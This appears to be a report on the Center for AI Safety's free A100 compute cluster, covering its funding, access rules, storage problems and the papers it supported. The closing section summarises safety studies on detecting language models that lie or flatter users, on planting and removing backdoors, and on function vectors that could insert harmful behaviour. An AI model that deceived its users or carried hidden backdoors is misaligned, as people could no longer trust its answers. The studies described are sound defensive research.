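# The Center for AI Safety compute cluster for academic safety research

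## What is the CAIS compute cluster, why was it set up, and who pays for it?

The CAIS compute cluster is a group of servers with Nvidia A100 graphics processors that researchers working on AI safety can use for free. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, rents the servers in Oracle's cloud. CAIS opened the cluster in February 2023 with 256 processors, mainly for academics, who seldom have such hardware to themselves. By 2026 the cluster had 80 processors, and CAIS had stopped taking new applications from outside the organization.

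CAIS was new when it set up the cluster. According to its 2022 tax return, which Intellispect reproduces, it was founded in April 2022, had five staff at the end of that year, and spent $816,760 during the year. The front page of its website, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, lists three kinds of work: safety research, advocacy for safety standards, and building up the field of safety researchers. CAIS counts the cluster as field-building.

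### Why language models outgrow a university lab

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many small calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, but they also suit neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and most AI models now train and run on them. A cluster connects many servers, or nodes, through a fast network so that one job can run on several of them. Users measure their usage in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. TechRadar's *Scientists can get massive discounts when renting Nvidia’s A100 GPUs* describes a US government supercomputer where a three-hour job on seven nodes counts as 21 node-hours. CAIS's cluster has eight GPUs per node, so a job of that size would use 168 GPU-hours there.

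Memory is the first constraint on a lab that works with large language models. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually take up two bytes each. The largest of the Llama 2 models that Meta released in 2023 has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, and each A100 GPU in CAIS's cluster holds 80 gigabytes. Just running the model to answer questions, without compressing it, therefore requires two GPUs. Retraining it with the standard method requires far more memory, because each weight also needs a gradient (the direction in which to change it), a more precise copy and two running averages. The total is about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for the whole model, which fills 14 A100s before the model processes any text. The cluster's GPUs are grouped in nodes of eight, so retraining takes two full nodes.

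Researchers can work around this by compressing the weights, or by leaving them unchanged and training a small set of extra ones, and these methods are enough for plenty of safety work. But a group that wants to know whether a safeguard survives full retraining, or to repeat a test across a dozen models and settings, soon needs more than one machine.

The network matters as much as the chips, because GPUs that train a model together have to exchange results at every step. The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, the form researchers used to request access, lists the speed between nodes as 1,600 gigabits per second. Sending 140 gigabytes at that speed takes 0.7 seconds. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection it would take almost two minutes, and a training run has thousands of steps. A lab that buys servers one grant at a time can therefore own a good number of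 GPUs and still be unable to train a large model across them.

Some universities are fairly well supplied. UChicago Computer Science lists at least 148 GPUs in its own cluster, more than half of what CAIS had at launch. Most of them (84) are A40s, with 48 gigabytes each and four to a server. Ten are H100s, the A100's successor, with 80 gigabytes each. Together those ten have 800 gigabytes, less than the 1,120 gigabytes above. A department like this can do a lot of work on small and medium-sized models without outside help, but it has to share the machines among everyone in computer science, and only a small part of them study AI safety.

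### The case for sharing, and for renting

By June 2022, well before CAIS launched its cluster, the alignment researcher Lauro Langosco had suggested on the forum LessWrong that an organization independent of any university could run a shared cluster for academic alignment groups and independent researchers. Langosco knew of nobody willing to run it, and wrote the post mainly to survey how useful more computing power would be to people in the field. Langosco thought academic groups were held back by university rules, which made it slow to buy equipment and hard to pay engineers competitive salaries, and by each running a few servers of their own, which took many researcher-hours and lacked economies of scale.

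A commenter replied that nobody should build a cluster, because Google was already giving researchers free time on its AI chips through the TPU Research Cloud. Much of that time went unused because applicants had to cover the ordinary cloud charges around it. The commenter estimated that some researchers were missing out on more than $50,000 a month of chip time for lack of less than $500 a month, which a donor could pay. Langosco found this largely persuasive but worried that Google might end the program at any time, so a shared cluster would be safer in the long run. The commenter answered that researchers would then just be back where they had started, whereas an organization that bought hardware would be left with equipment that went out of date. The commenter also argued that renting is nearly always better than buying for deep learning.

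The CAIS cluster combines ideas from both sides of this exchange, though CAIS may not have followed it. The cluster is a shared resource of the kind Langosco had in mind, outside any university and with its own engineers, but its hardware is rented. The advice to use Google's spare chips also had a practical weakness, because much research code runs on Nvidia GPUs and needs rewriting for other chips.

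In *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter reviewing its first full year, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that useful safety research often requires the most advanced models, but that running large models is expensive and cumbersome, which keeps many researchers from doing this work. The difficulty matters as much as the expense, and the program offers a dedicated support team along with the GPUs, according to its web page, *CAIS Compute Cluster*. That support addresses Langosco's complaint about researchers who spend their days looking after servers.

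Steven Basart, who leads research and development at CAIS, argued that a large group of researchers should share the cost of one system "rather than each researcher spending millions" on a private one. His argument appears in *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* (2024), a customer story that WEKA published to market its storage software, which it sells to CAIS.

How much a shared cluster saves depends on how unevenly researchers use GPUs. A group needs many during the week of an experiment, then hardly any while it studies the results and writes. As an invented example, suppose 20 groups each need 16 GPUs in one week out of ten. If every group buys its own, they own 320 between them and leave nine tenths idle on average. If they share, and their busy weeks fall at random, no more than five groups are busy at once in about 99 weeks out of 100, so 80 GPUs are enough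 in those weeks. In practice, busy weeks often coincide because machine-learning researchers work toward the same few conference deadlines. A shared cluster is therefore fullest when its users need it most, and sharing saves less than this example suggests, though still a great deal.

CAIS makes the cluster free, rather than charging its users, because it wants more safety research to exist. Basart told WEKA that the aim was to increase the number of people working on AI safety or the amount of work they produce. Offering free GPUs for safety research helps people already in the field, and presumably gives machine learning professors with no settled interest in safety a reason to start a project there.

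### From 256 GPUs to 80

The Center for AI Safety says it launched the cluster in February 2023, and by March its website had a public call for applications. The application form lists 256 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or about 20 terabytes in total. Oracle puts eight of these GPUs in each node, so the cluster had 32 nodes.

CAIS's page still listed 256 GPUs in 2025. It listed 80, or ten nodes, in May 2026 and again in late November, without giving a date or reason for the reduction. Going by the Llama 2 example, the original cluster could fit at most 16 full retraining runs at once, and the present one can fit five.

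The date of the change on the page is a poor guide to when the GPUs left the cluster, because CAIS does not keep all the numbers there up to date. In November 2026 CAIS still credited the cluster there with about 100 papers, although the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) had counted 109 two years earlier. WEKA's case study from spring 2024 reports the speed of the new storage system "across an initial 10-node cluster", and ten of Oracle's A100 nodes hold exactly 80 GPUs. CAIS most likely moved ten nodes to the new system first and left the other 22 for later, but the working cluster may have been smaller than the advertised one for some of the time.

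The cluster may have shrunk partly because its hardware is old. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and Oracle now offers nodes with newer, faster H100, H200 and B200 chips. An organization that rents can drop old GPUs when a contract ends, which is the advantage the commenter on Langosco's post had in mind. If CAIS has moved some of its budget to newer chips for its own staff, the fall from 256 to 80 GPUs overstates the loss in its total computing power, but not the loss in what it offers outsiders. CAIS has not announced such a move on the cluster's page.

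### What it costs

One figure for the cost is public. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile drawn from the nonprofit's tax filings, lists $2.8 million next to the compute cluster for 2023 and $1.2 million next to CAIS's other field-building. Impala does not label the amounts, but they are almost certainly expenses, because charities use the tax form to report what they spent on each of their main programs. If so, the cluster cost more than three times as much in 2023 as all of CAIS spent in 2022.

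Running continuously for a year (8,760 hours), 256 GPUs supply 2,242,560 GPU-hours and 80 supply 700,800. Each dollar in the hourly price of an A100 therefore adds $2.24 million a year to the cost of the larger cluster and $0.70 million to that of the smaller. From the start of February to the end of December 2023, the 256 GPUs could have supplied about 2.05 million GPU-hours. As a rough check, dividing $2.8 million by that total gives about $1.36 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, 80 GPUs would cost about $960,000 a year.

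These are estimates, not CAIS's bill, and they could be well off. They are based on all 256 GPUs being available from the first day, but WEKA says the team scaled the cluster up over time. If the average over those months was only half the final size, the hourly figure doubles to $2.73. The estimates cover every hour a GPU was available, whether or not it was in use, and include whatever CAIS charged to the program for support staff and storage. Basart told WEKA that storage costs fell by 90% after CAIS began to use the disks already inside the GPU nodes, but WEKA gives no dollar amounts. If Oracle gave CAIS a nonprofit discount, the $1.36 already reflects it, so a university paying list price might have paid a good deal more for the same hours, and the market value of what CAIS gave away could be considerably higher than the $2.8 million it spent.

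### Who pays

CAIS pays for the cluster, and donors pay for CAIS. Which donors' money went into the GPUs is not public.

The largest known source in the period is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which directs much of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records $5,160,000 in November 2022, three months before the cluster opened. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records another $4,025,729 in April 2023. That October, Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended a final $1,866,559, which it called an "exit grant" and expected to cover about a year of operations. The three grants total just over $11 million. All were general support, which a nonprofit may spend as it sees fit, and none of the announcements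 mentions a cluster. CAIS may have used about a quarter of the total to cover the $2.8 million for 2023.

Open Philanthropy earmarked money for CAIS when it had a particular program in mind. In the month the cluster launched, it recommended $1,433,000 for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and some competition prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. There is no similar grant for the GPUs, so Open Philanthropy probably didn't set out to fund the cluster specifically, though its money may still have paid for it.

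CAIS also had other money. At the end of 2022, its tax return showed $5.9 million in cash and nothing yet spent on information technology. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles what grantmakers report to the tax authorities, lists two payments from Good Ventures in 2023 totaling $9,185,729, exactly the sum of the November 2022 and April 2023 grants. If Grantable has the year right, most of the cash CAIS held when it was planning the cluster came from someone else. The return also classes almost all of CAIS's net assets, $5.84 million, as carrying donor restrictions. Such restrictions can tie a gift to a purpose or a period of time, so a gift meant for the cluster could be among them. The public copy of a charity's return omits donors' names, so outsiders have to trace gifts through grantmakers' records.

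Grantable lists nine grantmakers that gave CAIS a total of $13.0 million for 2023 and 2024. The second largest, after Good Ventures, was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave $2.5 million. It manages funds for private donors, who need not be named. OpenAI's foundation gave $333,333 in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* lists $1 million that year from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and also does not mention GPUs. In its review of 2024, CAIS credits Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, with supporting a competition for new safety benchmarks, but it names no sponsor in the passage on the cluster.

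The loss of Open Philanthropy, its largest known donor, may have led CAIS to shrink the cluster, but the dates fit only loosely. The exit grant should have lasted until about October 2024, and CAIS's page still listed 256 GPUs in 2025. CAIS also had other funding. At the 2023 rate, Tallinn's gift alone would have paid for running 80 GPUs for a year.

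## How did researchers get access, and how was computing time shared?

When CAIS first called for applications, in March 2023, researchers had to submit a written proposal to get time on the cluster. CAIS accepted proposals in four areas of what it calls ML safety. Robustness means keeping a model working well under attack or in conditions that were not in its training. Monitoring means detecting hidden or harmful behavior, such as a backdoor planted by an attacker. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intended. Systemic safety is the loosest of the four and includes using machine learning to defend other computer systems, which is presumably why a paper on detecting Android malware is among the work CAIS credits to the cluster.

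CAIS preferred projects on large language models and gave weight to what the applicants had already published.

### What counted as safety research

The call excluded capabilities research, which makes models more capable in general. It also excluded projects that would make a model safer only by making it more capable. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects*, CAIS holds its own staff to the same rule because it wants its work to improve safety "differentially", meaning by more than it improves general capabilities. AI companies already have commercial reasons to build more capable models, so any safety gains that come with capability will probably happen without a charity's help.

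Two projects about false statements, one real and one hypothetical, show how the eligibility rule applies. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, whose work is on CAIS's list of supported projects, built a lie detector that asks a language model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and uses the answers to assess whether the model was lying. The project is eligible because it helps users detect lies without making the model more capable. In the hypothetical project, a team proposes to train a model on more and better reference books so that it makes fewer false statements. This would raise the model's score on a truthfulness test, but it would also raise its score on a history exam for the same reason, so under the rule CAIS should reject the proposal.

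Many proposals are harder to sort. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by CAIS researchers, argued that most language model benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, closely track general capabilities and training compute, according to CAIS's review of that year. A better safety score is therefore weak evidence that a project passes the test. A reviewer would want to know whether the score rises while general ability stays the same, but nobody can know that before the experiments are run.

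CAIS seems to have applied the rule flexibly. Its list of supported papers includes *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, which is about getting more useful numerical summaries of text from a model, and *SPFormer*, which is about a better design for image-recognition models. Judging by their titles, both look closer to capabilities research than to any of the four areas. Reviewers may have seen a safety argument in the proposals, or researchers who already had accounts may have used them for related work.

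### From an open call to a closed one

CAIS narrowed access in steps. At some point before April 2025, it wrote on the application form that, with its "current limited capacity", the form was primarily for professors, though others could still apply. By April 2025 it had added a sentence above this one saying that it was not taking any applications. It left the older text in place, so in November 2025 the form still included both the notice that applications were closed and the encouragement for people who weren't professors to apply.

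According to the cluster's web page, in 2025 CAIS accepted new outside applicants only if they held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. By May 2026 it was accepting no new outside applications, and the page's wording was the same on November 25, 2026. The restriction covered only new applications for external access, so CAIS's own staff and groups that already had accounts could presumably keep using the cluster.

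The cluster's application form was closed in November 2026, but other text on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) website still suggested that researchers could apply. The description supplied to search engines for the *Compute Cluster* page still described CAIS as "launching an initiative" and ended with "Apply here", and the page's menu linked to the closed form. On November 24, *CAIS Field Building* listed the cluster among the center's active projects and offered researchers free access. These texts are most likely out of date. The notice under the eligibility heading is the one to go by, because it is the only text that deals directly with who can apply.

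### The Schmidt Sciences route

Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, brought the cluster into its own grant program. In February 2025, it announced 27 projects in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*. An equal split of the $10 million would give each project about $370,000. Grantees also got computing support from CAIS and access to OpenAI's models through its API. With both, a group can retrain an open model or study its internals on CAIS's GPUs, then check whether its findings hold for a closed commercial model.

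A second call followed in March. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), it offered up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months, again with access to CAIS's computing resources and OpenAI credits. Grantees could expect a yearly meeting with each other, other funders and safety researchers from the leading AI companies. Applicants first sent up to 500 words, and Schmidt Sciences then invited some to write a full proposal. Universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in any country could apply.

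The 2025 call covered a much narrower range of topics than CAIS's own call. It was about models that do more computing while they answer a question, usually by reasoning at length first, and it excluded safety research on training that had no connection to this. Detecting backdoors in image-recognition models, a kind of work on CAIS's list, would not have qualified.

Researchers also had to win a grant before they could get the free GPUs, so the offer went to groups that already had some money. At the rough 2023 cost of $1.36 per GPU-hour, a full $500,000 grant would pay for about 42 A100s for a year if the group spent nothing on people. Few groups could do that, since salaries take up much of most research budgets, so the free GPUs were surely welcome, but groups with no grant needed them more. The arrangement helped CAIS because another organization had already vetted the projects. Schmidt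 Sciences did not mention in either of its announcements whether it paid CAIS for the computing time.

The partnership may since have ended. Granted AI, a site that collects funding calls, describes a 2026 call that lets applicants request either money for computing or access to Schmidt Sciences' own computing resources. Its description of those resources doesn't mention CAIS. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with CAIS closing the cluster to outsiders.

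### Choosing by track record

CAIS in 2023 and Schmidt Sciences in 2025 both considered applicants' past work, which makes practical sense. Training a large model across several servers takes skill, and a published record is an easy way to check for that skill, which a promising proposal may not show. CAIS also pays for its rented GPUs whether or not anyone uses them, so a group that gets an allocation and then stalls can waste a lot of money.

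The drawback of selecting researchers by their record is that the same groups tend to win each time. Bo Li of the University of Illinois, whom CAIS lists among the cluster's collaborators, received one of the 27 Schmidt grants, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, a co-author of one of the best-known papers on CAIS's list, also received one. Selection by record didn't shut out everyone else. Li's colleague Daniel Kang, who won a grant to test how well AI agents carry out complex cyberattacks, isn't among the collaborators CAIS names, though CAIS names only some of them.

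CAIS wants to draw more people into AI safety, so the group most likely to publish is often the wrong one to pick. An established professor can ask for GPUs elsewhere and would probably have written a safety paper anyway, while a newcomer to the field is a riskier choice but might not have written one without the cluster. The problem is smaller for students, who can get an account through a professor and need no record of their own. Independent researchers can't get access that way, although some work from outside universities did get onto CAIS's list. In 2023 CAIS could have reserved one of its original 32 nodes, or 3% of its capacity, for first-time applicants. That would have been worth trying, and if CAIS did something similar informally, it hasn't published it.

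### What happens to a job

According to the Center for AI Safety's *Getting Started*, part of the cluster's manual, new users ask their principal investigator, the head of their research group, to contact an administrator, who issues a username. The user then connects over the internet to a login node, a shared machine for preparing work, where heavy computing is not allowed. The GPUs are in the Oracle servers.

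Users access the GPUs through Slurm, open-source software that queues jobs and assigns GPUs to them. They can request an interactive session or submit a batch job. An interactive session gives the user a live command line on a GPU node, which is useful for debugging but keeps the GPU reserved even while the user is thinking. A batch job is a script that runs unattended. Its first lines specify how many nodes and GPUs it needs and for how long, and each GPU comes with two processor cores by default. The Center for AI Safety's *Running jobs* recommends debugging interactively before submitting the batch job. Slurm marks the job as pending until enough GPUs are free and its priority is high enough, then runs it and writes the results to a file.

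The manual's sample output is poor evidence that CAIS users could get the newer H100 chips. It shows an A100 in one chapter and an H100 in another, but both samples have the same temperature, power draw and hardware address, so somebody probably made one by editing the other.

The queue has to handle very different kinds of work. Basart told WEKA that some users ran many reinforcement-learning simulations at once, each on a single GPU, while others studied large language models. Small jobs can block large ones. If ten single-GPU jobs are spread across the current cluster's ten nodes, one on each, they use only 10 of the 80 GPUs, but a job that needs all eight GPUs on one node can't start. An operator can prevent this by packing small jobs onto the same nodes or by keeping some nodes free for large jobs.

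CAIS has not published any cap on the number of GPUs that one user or group can hold at once, any maximum job length, or the formula that ranks waiting jobs. It's also unclear whether CAIS's own researchers, who share the cluster, get priority over outsiders. Other academic clusters are more open about their rules. *Guide for Slurm*, from WashU CHPC, the computing center at Washington University in St. Louis, sets a limit of 24 GPUs per user and 32 per account. Arias, in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model*, explains how a cluster shared by ten institutions prioritizes fairness between them over first come, first served. Without a cap or a fairness rule, one group could fill all 80 of CAIS's GPUs on a Friday evening and keep everyone else waiting over the weekend. CAIS may well have such rules and share them privately with its users, but an outside group deciding whether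 to apply could not estimate how much computing time it would get.

### Who looks after the users

The support team that CAIS advertises is probably small. The Center for AI Safety's job advertisement *DevOps Engineer*, online in July 2025, is for one engineer who would maintain the cluster with the cloud provider, help users with technical problems, monitor usage, plan capacity and build websites for research projects. The salary is $100,000 to $140,000 a year, which at the 2023 rate would pay for running 8 to 12 GPUs for a year. That is a lot for a cluster of 80 GPUs, but users may well gain more from the engineer than from the extra GPUs.

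The engineer also writes billing reports, although CAIS calls access to the cluster free. WEKA calls it "subsidized". The reports may help CAIS check Oracle's charges or divide the cost among its own programs, or they may go to a partner that pays for its grantees' hours.

### Storage, and one user's 50 terabytes

In the cluster's first year, storage gave CAIS more trouble than the GPUs did, according to Basart's account to WEKA. CAIS started with Oracle's standard file storage service, which kept the data on separate machines and sent it to the GPU nodes over the network. Training data often consists of millions of small files, and before reading each one the system has to look up where it is and who may open it. These lookups, called metadata operations, became the bottleneck. If each lookup took a millisecond, for example, a single process reading a million files one by one would spend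 almost 17 minutes on lookups in every pass, and expensive GPUs might sit idle.

Researchers made the problem worse when they tried to avoid the slow network by copying popular datasets onto every node. Several kept their own copies of the same data, and CAIS had set no limits. After one user unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of synthetic data during a training run, the team investigated and found duplicates throughout the system.

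By April 2024 CAIS had moved its data onto the fast disks inside the GPU nodes, using WEKA's software to join them into one shared file system. It had considered Lustre, a free alternative, but worried that it would take too much work to run. CAIS had been paying for the disks, which come with Oracle's nodes, without getting much use out of them. WEKA's *Center for AI Safety*, a later version of the same case study, still includes two figures that don't quite match. Basart said 70% of the disk capacity had gone unused, while WEKA said utilization rose from less than 20% to 100%.

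Besides the 90% cut in storage costs, WEKA reports CAIS's estimate that storage is now five times as fast. WEKA doesn't make clear whether the 90% accounts for its own license fee, or what CAIS measured to estimate the speedup. A large saving is still plausible, since CAIS no longer had to rent a separate storage service. One drawback of the new design is that users can no longer put files directly on a node's own disks, because the shared file system uses them. Another is that CAIS loses storage whenever it gives up GPU nodes, because the disks are in those nodes.

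CAIS also introduced storage quotas. Each user now gets 500 gigabytes and each group shares a terabyte, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Storage*, and the system enforces both limits automatically. Users who exceed their quota may be unable to save anything new until they delete some files. The 50 terabytes from that one training run would fill the quotas of 100 users. The same file system, which every node can read, also has a place for models and datasets, so users have less reason to keep private copies.

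The storage limits are enough for most projects but tight for the largest. A user can store three versions of the largest Llama 2 model, at 140 gigabytes each. Fully retraining that model takes much more space, because resuming after an interruption requires a saved full-precision copy of the weights and two running averages. At 12 bytes per weight, these come to 840 gigabytes. A single save exceeds the user's quota and takes up most of the group's, and a careful user keeps the previous save until the new one is complete. A group would need to ask CAIS for more space, which the manual allows, before safely starting a project of that size.

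## Which research groups and papers did it support?

On the cluster's web page, the Center for AI Safety lists 16 professors as collaborators and 53 papers as work the cluster supported. The professors come from 14 universities, ten of them in the United States. The other four are Cambridge, ETH Zurich, Tübingen and KAIST in South Korea.

About half of the professors study attacks on software or models and defenses against them. Dawn Song and David Wagner of Berkeley, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Yizheng Chen of Maryland come from computer security. Chen and Wagner co-wrote two of the supported papers, one on Android malware and one that presents a large new dataset of vulnerable source code. Matthias Hein of Tübingen, Jinwoo Shin of KAIST, Bo Li of Illinois and Cihang Xie of UC Santa Cruz work on robustness, often in image recognition.

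David Bau of Northeastern works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. David Krueger of Cambridge and Scott Niekum of UMass Amherst do work closer to alignment. Percy Liang of Stanford and Robin Jia of USC study language models. The other three are an assistant professor at Columbia, an assistant professor at Wisconsin-Madison, and an associate professor of biomedical data science at Stanford.

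Among the 16 professors, Wagner is an author of six papers on the list, Bau and Song of five each, and Liang and Tramèr of none. Xiangyu Zhang of Purdue, who is not one of the 16, is an author of four. The list has only about half of the papers CAIS credits to the cluster, so a professor with no paper on it may still have used the GPUs.

Some users worked outside universities. Owain Evans, an alignment researcher then affiliated with Oxford, co-wrote four of the papers. His co-authors on one of them included an independent researcher and staff of the UK AI Safety Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The acknowledgments of that paper include SERI MATS, a training program for new safety researchers, and Lauro Langosco, who commented on the paper and had proposed a shared cluster in 2022. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote another paper on the list.

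### Experiments on what models learn

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained on a fact in one direction often can't state it in the other. A model that learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, for example, may be unable to say who the first woman in space was, as a person could. The researchers had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as a composer named Uriah Hawthorne, so that no model could have seen the facts before. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on 30 paraphrases of each fact. After training on sentences that put the description first, the largest version gave the right name for a description in 96.7% of tests, but the right description for a name in only 0.1%.

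When the training sentences put the name first and the test put it last, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. Larger models did no better. Training on other facts in both orders, to show that facts can be reversed, didn't help either. Yet models can reverse a fact that appears in their prompt, which suggests that the problem is how training stores facts rather than how the models reason.

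The team also tested GPT-4 on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama models without such training had a similar gap.

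Other researchers soon found ways to reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks as well as by predicting the next word, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computing, these models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary ones. The curse therefore came from a way of training that most language models shared in 2023.

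Evans also helped lead the work on the lie detector that asks unrelated questions. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model got the same question right when asked normally. They wrote 48 yes-or-no questions, some about lying, some about simple facts and some with no sensible answer. They asked each one separately, resetting the conversation every time, and used a simple statistical classifier to turn the answers into a probability that the model had lied. They trained the classifier only on lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5.

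They scored the detector by the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored above 0.99 on topics left out of its training and 0.98 on models that lied about only one topic. The score fell to 0.76 in 52 role-playing scenarios where nobody told the model to lie, such as one with a salesperson who had a bad product to sell. It was 0.42, worse than guessing, for answers that flattered a user's mistaken opinion, but 0.74 when the detector used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of the words. Results on other models were mostly good but inconsistent. On five fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, the detector scored at least 0.87 on four and 0.46 on the fifth.

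The detector's output closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next few answers, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96. It seems to detect a tendency to keep lying more than the lie itself, so it can miss a model that lies once and is honest afterward. Users also have to choose a cutoff above which an answer counts as a lie, and the right cutoff varied between experiments. The team did not test lies that a model learns by accident during reinforcement learning, which matter a great deal to safety researchers. The method was a promising first attempt in 2023, but those scores are not evidence about today's models.

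Bau's group looked inside models instead. A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as words paired with their opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, asked where the model represents that task. They concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another, and proceeded in three steps:

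1. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with good examples of the task.
2. They ran the model on prompts with scrambled examples, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They took the heads with the largest effects across many tasks and added up their average outputs for one task. They called the sum a function vector.

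In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, ten heads were enough. The team then gave the model a word with no examples and added the vector to its internal state. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. The team tested only words the model could handle when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector carries.

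Some vectors can be combined. The team added and subtracted vectors for simpler tasks to make one for naming the capital of the last country in a list. With this vector, the model was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt contained ten examples instead. With a vector made the same way for giving the opposite of the last word, the model was right only 7% of the time, compared with 25% with examples.

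Function vectors are harder to interpret than to use. When the team translated the antonym vector into its 100 most likely words and built a new vector from those words, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which tests newer models including Gemma 2, also concludes that function vectors work in ways this kind of translation misses. The basic effect seems reliable, since Hendel and colleagues independently found something similar in 2023. Safety researchers could use function vectors to check which task a model is carrying out, though Todd and colleagues warn that someone could also use them to insert harmful behavior.

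### Repairing models after training

Developers usually fix a flaw by finding inputs that trigger it and training the model on them, which does nothing for flaws they haven't found. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried to do without the triggering inputs. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the small change to an input that hurts the model most, then trains the model to cope with it. Latent adversarial training makes the change partway through the model, in its internal state:

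$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the first part of the model and $g$ is the rest. $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the correct answer, $L$ measures the error, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The inner step finds the worst disturbance $\delta_i$ up to a size $\epsilon$, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes. Casper and colleagues reasoned that a flaw that is hard to trigger by changing the input may be easier to trigger by changing the model's internal state, because the internal state is a more compact description of what the model is processing.

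They planted eight backdoors in each model, trained it further on clean data with each method, and tested it on normal data, unfamiliar attacks and the backdoors. For image recognition, they plotted accuracy on normal images against accuracy under attack. The gain in the area under that curve was 68% larger with the latent method than with ordinary adversarial training, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for backdoors triggered by a small patch. The gain was 1.5% larger for backdoors triggered by natural features of a photo, and the advantage for a text classifier was about 1%.

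On Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, the latent method removed backdoors better with one dataset, and the ordinary method did better with another. Under some settings, both methods made a backdoor more entrenched, which is a serious drawback when developers don't know a backdoor exists and so can't check for it. The latent method also takes more tuning, because its results depend on which layer the disturbance goes into.

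Sometimes the flaw is something the model should never have learned, such as private data or copyrighted text. Retraining from scratch without that material would work, but it costs too much. The obvious shortcut, called gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, so that each step makes the unwanted text less likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that this soon ruins the model, which begins to write gibberish. Gradient ascent keeps pushing just as hard on text the model has already forgotten. Their method multiplies each push by a weight:

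$$W = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model now gives the unwanted text, $p_0$ is the probability it gave at the start, and $\beta$ is a setting. At first the two probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1, as in gradient ascent. With $\beta$ set to 1, the weight drops to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. The model still drifts from its starting point, but Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that the drift grows logarithmically with the number of steps, while under gradient ascent it grows linearly.

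The researchers tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors, using the same 7-billion-parameter chat model. The test compares the treated model with one that was never trained on the deleted authors, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass. Only the new method, combined with ordinary training on the authors to keep, passed when forgetting 10% of the authors while preserving most of the model's general ability. After some tuning, it also passed at 50% and 90%, whereas earlier methods struggled even at 10%.

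A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference between the two models. A determined questioner might still be able to extract some of the information, and Zhang and colleagues left tests with adversarial prompts to future work. Other researchers took up the method, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes it as a way to avoid the collapse that gradient ascent causes.

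### CAIS's own papers on the list

At least nine of the 53 papers, or 17%, come wholly or partly from CAIS. Dan Hendrycks, its director, is an author of eight, and CAIS counts the ninth as its own research in its review of 2023. The number may be a little higher, because one entry lists no authors and several list only one. Even so, outside groups wrote most of the listed work.

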